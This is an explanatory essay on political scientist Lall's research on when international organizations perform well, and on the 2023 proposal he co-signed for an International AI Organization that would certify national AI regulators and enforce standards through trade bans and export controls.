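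Formal rules seem to have mattered more at the WFP than Lall allows. He explains in a footnote that the United States usually chose not to block the Cold War projects because it expected to lose a majority vote. The FAO also formally had majority voting, but it almost always decided by consensus. In another footnote, Lall mentions that the WFP's head gained some policy-making powers from the FAO's director-general only in the early 1990s. The WFP's charity partners grew from 170 to 1,120 between 1988 and 1998, so its alliances and formal powers expanded at about the same time.

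Lall also describes the WFP's rules inconsistently. In the article, he says its founders designed it to have "extensive policy autonomy", much like the FAO, but in the introduction to the book, he says it had to overcome "stringent formal constraints". Both descriptions fit his claim that rules do not determine how well an organization works, but the two agencies are well matched for comparison only if the first is right.

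A bigger difficulty is that the agencies do different work. Most of the WFP's money goes on food and transport, so its administrative share is bound to look low next to that of a body that collects data and gives advice. Lall warns in the book that simple cost comparisons can mislead for this reason. Counting people fed is also easier than showing that advice reduced hunger. His statistical checks allow for differences between issue areas such as health and education, but both agencies are in the same area.

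The book adds a third food agency, the International Fund for Agricultural Development, and a comparison of four health organizations. Lall finds that the World Health Organization (WHO) and the UN's AIDS programme lost autonomy and performed worse over time, while Gavi, which funds vaccines, and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria gained autonomy and improved. Again, the better performers have narrower jobs with results that are easier to count.

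### A misleading summary

In the book's second chapter, Lall writes that officials can bring organizations closer to their purpose "by defying the wishes of powerful states". The WFP, for example, did some of its best work when its most powerful member wanted something else. When APSA gave Lall its dissertation prize in 2019, the award committee wrote that he finds that organizations "'work' when states want them to work". This is close to the opposite of what he argues in the book and in the article, which came out while he was still a doctoral candidate.

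The committee's sentence is true in a weaker sense. States create these organizations and supply most of their money, and a powerful state can do great damage, as the United States did when it halted its funding of the WHO in 2020, so an organization works only as long as its members hold back. But in Lall's account, they hold back because interfering has become difficult or disadvantageous, even though they may still want to. The committee also wrote that he had asked staff to assess their organizations' performance, but the survey questions behind the article and the book's autonomy index are about who makes policy and how.

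### What reviewers said

Steinebach (2024), in a review headed *Making International Institutions Work*, called the theory compelling but complained that officials, who are central to it, are mostly missing from the empirical analysis. Lall does not explain why some bureaucracies fight for their independence and others do not. Steinebach also noted that organizations with similar autonomy can perform very differently. The 2017 estimates support this point, since autonomy in practice, age, size and field offices together explain only 22% of the variation in average ratings.

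In a review essay, Edward Mansfield asked why governments and others keep supporting organizations that perform badly, and how a failing one can recover. He also noted that organizations that perform well can have harmful side effects. Any performance measure based on stated objectives can miss that harm.

### Ratings, transparency and pressure

Lall's 2021 article on the financial consequences of ratings partly answers Mansfield's first question. Donors had started rating organizations to spend their money better, but in data on 53 organizations from 2000 to 2016, some with high ratings got no increase in funding and some with low ratings had no cut. Ratings affected funding more where organizations faced stronger competition for resources, and where they had deeper and wider alliances. A poorly rated organization with few rivals and few partners might therefore keep its income for years.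 The findings also weaken one step in the book's argument that success leads to autonomy, since good results do not reliably bring in money.

Lall argues in the book that autonomy need not make organizations less accountable, because even when governments have less control, organizations can answer to the public through complaints procedures, independent evaluations and rules on access to information.

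He tested the last of these with Dan Honig and Bradley Parks in *When Does Transparency Improve Institutional Performance?* They studied about 20,000 aid projects that 12 donor agencies financed in 183 countries. Access-to-information policies were associated with better results only where people could appeal refusals to an independent body. The explanation is that officials tend to refuse requests that would expose poor work. Staff also seemed to change their behaviour in anticipation of appeals.

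These officials are less admirable than those in the book and closer to the ones in rogue-agency theories. The study also gives a formal rule an important role. That is consistent with the book, where Lall says formal rules can matter if someone is able to enforce them, but it suggests that autonomous staff need monitoring too.

In an article printed in 2025, Lall asked why some organizations adopt such accountability measures. Adoption was more common in fields with many international non-governmental organizations, even when he counted only those based in powerful member states. The link was stronger where the organization's tasks were hard to monitor. He argues that the non-governmental groups press governments, which then press the organization. Powerful states, which the book treats as the main threat to performance, can also help make an organization answerable to the public if they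 face enough pressure at home.

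## How did Lall come to AI governance, and what did he put his name to?

In the same year as his book, Lall and eleven co-authors published *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed that states create an International AI Organization (IAIO) to check how well each of them regulates AI. Lall's list of publications includes no other work on AI governance. He had used neural networks in his MIDAS program, but only to fill gaps in data.

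### The twelve authors

Robert Trager, the first author, is a political scientist who was a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, before moving to Oxford, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Robert Trager*. In 2023 he worked at Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government and at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization.

Several of Lall's co-authors also study international relations, including Allison Carnegie of Columbia, Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Ben Harack, an Oxford doctoral student. Others, such as Lennart Heim of GovAI and José Jaime Villalobos of the Legal Priorities Project, work on AI policy or law. Owen Larter and Simon Staffell worked for Microsoft, which the plan would regulate. According to a note on the first page, the report does not necessarily represent the views of the authors' employers.

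Neither Lall nor Trager seems to have explained publicly how Lall joined the group, and the report has no acknowledgements. Harack (2024) calls the project "a multidisciplinary effort" in a set of slides, *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, but does not describe how it came together. Lall had once been a visiting fellow at the Blavatnik School, but that does not show how he and Trager came to work together.

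Lall's share of the work is also unclear. The three corresponding authors, Trager, Harack and Anka Reuel of Stanford, are listed first and the other nine alphabetically, so Lall's eighth place doesn't indicate how much he wrote. He signed the proposals below, but any of them may have originated with his co-authors.

### Why only civilian AI?

The plan covers civilian AI, which the authors define as all AI except systems built under direct state authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. They focus on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models capable enough to endanger public safety.

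They had three reasons for starting with civilian AI. Companies were building most of the leading models. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, compared with about $3 billion from the US government. Governments were also already discussing civilian rules, so agreement looked possible, whereas arms control is slow and often fails. Finally, they hoped that methods of monitoring civilian AI could later help to govern military AI.

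The authors also write that the distinction depends on how people use the technology. This makes the boundary less clear, because a model that a company builds and an army later uses is civilian under the definition but military by use.

### How certification would work

The plan has four basic steps and two optional ones:

1. Governments with advanced AI industries set up regulators, help other countries do the same, and agree with them on minimum standards.
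2. The IAIO works with these regulators to write detailed standards for AI companies, data centres and the regulators themselves.
3. The IAIO certifies states that have adopted the standards in law and can enforce them. It does not certify companies or models, so the authors call this jurisdictional certification.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
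5. Optionally, they also stop exporting specialized chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.
6. Optionally, the IAIO makes these trade bans a condition of certification.

Governments could choose how to meet the standards. The authors describe one possible system with three kinds of licence. Developers would need one for any model that takes more than, for example, 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train. Companies that train large models would need a second, and data centres with more than about 1,000 high-end chips would need a third. Data centres would have to refuse computing power to unlicensed companies.

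In an invented example, Norland has a certificate and Sudland has none, because Sudland's regulator cannot inspect data centres. If a Sudland company trains a model that reads X-rays, Norland's hospitals cannot buy the model or a Sudland scanner that contains it. They also cannot buy a scanner from a third, certified state if its maker used the Sudland model. If Norland also controls exports, its chipmakers must stop supplying Sudland.

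Whether Sudland gives in depends on where its customers are. Suppose its companies earn $10 billion a year in profit from selling AI products abroad, and meeting the standards would cost the country $1 billion a year.

| Share of the profit that comes from certified states | Annual loss from import bans | Cheaper choice for Sudland |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 billion | Stay out |
| 10% | $1 billion | No difference |
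| 60% | $6 billion | Get certified |

The import bans therefore put little pressure on Sudland until some large markets join. Export controls could work with fewer members if those members make the chips.

Norland may also be tempted to cheat. Its hospitals want Sudland's cheap scanners, and if the bans are voluntary, Norland can let the scanners in and leave enforcement to others. The sixth step is meant to prevent this. If Norland stops enforcing the ban, it loses its certificate, and other certified states must refuse its AI products. Trager and colleagues argue that this reverses the usual problem with international agreements, because states would have to act together to avoid enforcing the rules.

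They admit that this stronger version would be harder to launch and could collapse if one important market left. Enforcement would also remain political, because the IAIO would still have to be willing to revoke a powerful member's certificate.

### Planes, ships and dirty money

The authors modelled the IAIO on three existing organizations.

| Organization | What it checks | What can happen to a state that falls short |
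|---|---|---|
| International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | How well each state oversees aviation safety | Other governments ban its airlines |
| International Maritime Organization | Whether states apply its shipping rules | Other governments detain its ships or turn them away |
| Financial Action Task Force (FATF) | Whether states have laws against money laundering and enforce them | The FATF puts it on a public "black" or "grey" list |

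The aviation and shipping bodies leave punishment to governments, as the IAIO would. The authors take from the FATF the idea of judging states on results as well as laws.

They also cite these organizations' records as evidence that the approach can work. Civil aviation had 41 accidents worldwide in 1944, the year of the ICAO's founding, and 23 in 2019, although passenger numbers had grown many thousandfold. But aircraft and navigation also improved enormously in that time. The share of countries complying with the FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022. That measures compliance, not the amount of money laundering, and they concede in a footnote that the FATF's effectiveness is hard to assess.

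The comparison with aviation also has a practical weakness. A foreign airliner has to land, and officials can inspect it then, but anyone who obtains an AI model can copy it and send it abroad in secret. Lall and his co-authors accept that export controls would have to develop further to deal with software.

### Why not copy the atomic energy agency?

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for AI. Under that model, international inspectors would monitor AI companies directly and refer violations to the UN Security Council.

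Trager and colleagues wanted national regulators to deal with the companies instead, and governments to impose the penalties through trade. They considered the Security Council too slow and too political for a technology that changes as fast as AI. They also expected countries with leading AI companies to resist foreign inspectors who might learn the companies' secrets. They saw no common interest among the leading AI powers as strong as the one nuclear powers share in stopping other countries from getting the bomb.

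They still borrowed from the IAEA. It reserves board seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, and the IAIO could do the same for AI. The IAIO could also track AI chips, much as the IAEA helps track nuclear material.

Trager and colleagues also compared the IAIO with two organizations that have no power to regulate: the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research, and CERN, the European physics laboratory. They thought similar bodies for AI could work alongside the IAIO, for example by supplying research for its standards.

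### Would the trade bans be legal?

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules restrict discrimination between trading partners, and an import ban on uncertified states treats some partners worse than others. The authors reply in an appendix that the rules allow exceptions to protect life, health and essential security. The WTO's agreement on technical barriers also favours measures that follow international standards, which the IAIO would supply.

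A ban might still have to pass the WTO's "necessity test", which depends on how important the aim is, how much the ban contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. The authors think the bans would probably pass if they reduced the risks from AI.

Their answer is more convincing for dangerous frontier models than for everything else the ban would cover. Testing the Sudland scanner looks like a less restrictive alternative for Norland than rejecting it because of where its software came from. Lall and his coauthors acknowledge that this part of the legal test would depend on how governments designed the controls.

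Enforcement might be harder than the legal case. Lall and his coauthors want certified states to require that any AI used in developing a product come from a certified state, but a customs officer cannot see which model helped design a part. They note that global supply chains can make AI products "nearly inscrutable" to regulators who cannot rely on each other's standards.

### Keeping laboratories' secrets

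An inspector who learns how a leading laboratory trains its models could pass that knowledge to a rival. Leaving inspections to each company's home government reduces this danger, but the IAIO would still need technical knowledge to write good standards.

Suppose a laboratory discovers how to train models with a tenth of the computing power. A model that once took 10²⁴ operations now takes 10²³ and no longer needs a licence. The IAIO should lower its threshold, but the laboratory's home government would have to explain why, and the explanation could reveal the discovery.

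The authors suggest copying how the IAEA handles secret intelligence. The agency limits access to a few staff, makes them sign confidentiality agreements and lets governments brief its director general privately. Carnegie and Austin Carson had earlier found that such protections led governments to share more. A government could also recommend a standard without giving the technical reason, although other states might then be less willing to accept it.

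Some standards, such as a test of whether a model will give instructions for terrorism, don't require secrets. For the others, the authors expect these procedures to help but not fully solve the problem.

### Who would write the rules?

States without frontier AI could end up obeying rules that others wrote, or losing access to major markets. The authors offer them seats on the board and help building regulators. The IAIO could also monitor companies for governments that cannot afford to, and it or another body would share safe AI technology.

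But the authors also want to give the states most advanced in AI extra influence, because those states might otherwise refuse to join. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a summary for GovAI, Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest "perhaps beginning with just a few major players". Countries that joined later would find many of the standards already in place.

Lall's research on banking gives reason to worry about this. He had argued that first movers shape technical rules and that latecomers can change little. He also expected large firms to win under the conditions the 2023 report describes, in which a small number of private organizations hold most of the expertise needed to write AI standards.

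The authors call industry capture "an ever-present concern" and point to the Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies wood and gives equal voting power to its environmental, social and economic members. However, they do not cite Lall's banking papers, and their conclusion names the International Accounting Standards Board as a model for an agile organization. In 2015 Lall had used the same board to show how large auditing firms get the rules they want. He was one of twelve authors and may not have agreed with every example in the report.

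The authors also make the plan conditional on "sufficient international consensus" about what the standards should be, and expect agreement to be easiest on threats to public safety. They wanted a global summit to start the process and governments to settle the organization's structure within six months. They cite as a precedent the ICAO's founding convention, which 52 governments negotiated in about a month in 1944. But they write that the major powers' interests are much closer in aviation than in AI.

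### How much of the plan reflects Lall's theory?

The paper proposes a board that would "mitigate against the organization being employed for political ends outside of its mandate". This resembles Lall's argument that states damage international organizations by using them for national ends, but the paper does not cite him there, so the connection is an inference. It cites his book once, on the value of a permanent secretariat independent of the members. It also describes Gavi and the Global Fund, two of the successes in his book, as partnerships that "have functioned effectively".

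Other parts of the plan fit his theory less well. The authors suggest that the IAIO's governing body could elect its staff for limited terms, which would make it harder for them to resist the members. The IAIO's main job would be to check compliance, which Lall's book classes as a task that states can monitor easily. He would therefore expect the IAIO to have less policy autonomy than an organization that runs field operations, and a government that wanted an ally certified would know which decision to influence.

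The paper also proposes that technical experts and civil society be represented on the board. That might help, since Lall expects partners outside government to defend an organization against its members. AI companies would help develop the standards, but they would be less reliable allies because the organization would set rules for them.

### What became of the proposal?

No government or UN body seems to have adopted the plan by late 2026. Britain held the first global summit on AI safety in November 2023, but governments did not use it to start setting up an IAIO. In September 2024 a UN advisory body published its final report on AI governance. Its recommendations included a policy dialogue, capacity development, a data framework and a global fund, according to the Foundation for Science and Technology's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2025). The UN report did not recommend an organization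 to certify states.

Microsoft, which employed two of the 2023 report's authors, kept drawing on the aviation model in *Global Governance* (2024), which includes the ICAO among its institutional analogies for AI. Researchers cite the 2023 report, for example in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of the dangers that arise when AI systems interact.

Another work that cites it, *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), recommends a conditional treaty instead. Harack had listed not needing a treaty as one of the IAIO's advantages. Without one, states could start the IAIO sooner, but they could also drop their trade bans more easily.

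In July 2025 Trager moderated a panel on AI governance in general. According to Digital Watch's *Laying the foundations for AI governance*, the speakers agreed on four obstacles: the speed of technical change, uncertainty about the future, geopolitical tension and the concentration of power in large technology companies. All four would also make it harder to set up an IAIO. Tension between the major powers is probably the most serious, because the import bans depend on large markets cooperating.

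### Lall's later work on AI

Lall has continued to study AI, apparently from a different angle. On 6 May 2025 he gave a talk in Oxford, "The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence: Evidence from Western Europe", according to Oxford's listing of talks. The title suggests an empirical study of a group of countries rather than a design for a global organization. When he became a full professor in September 2026, DPIR described his field as the political economy of "international cooperation, development, and technological change".

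Trager went on to direct the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the university. Its people page did not list Lall in April 2026.
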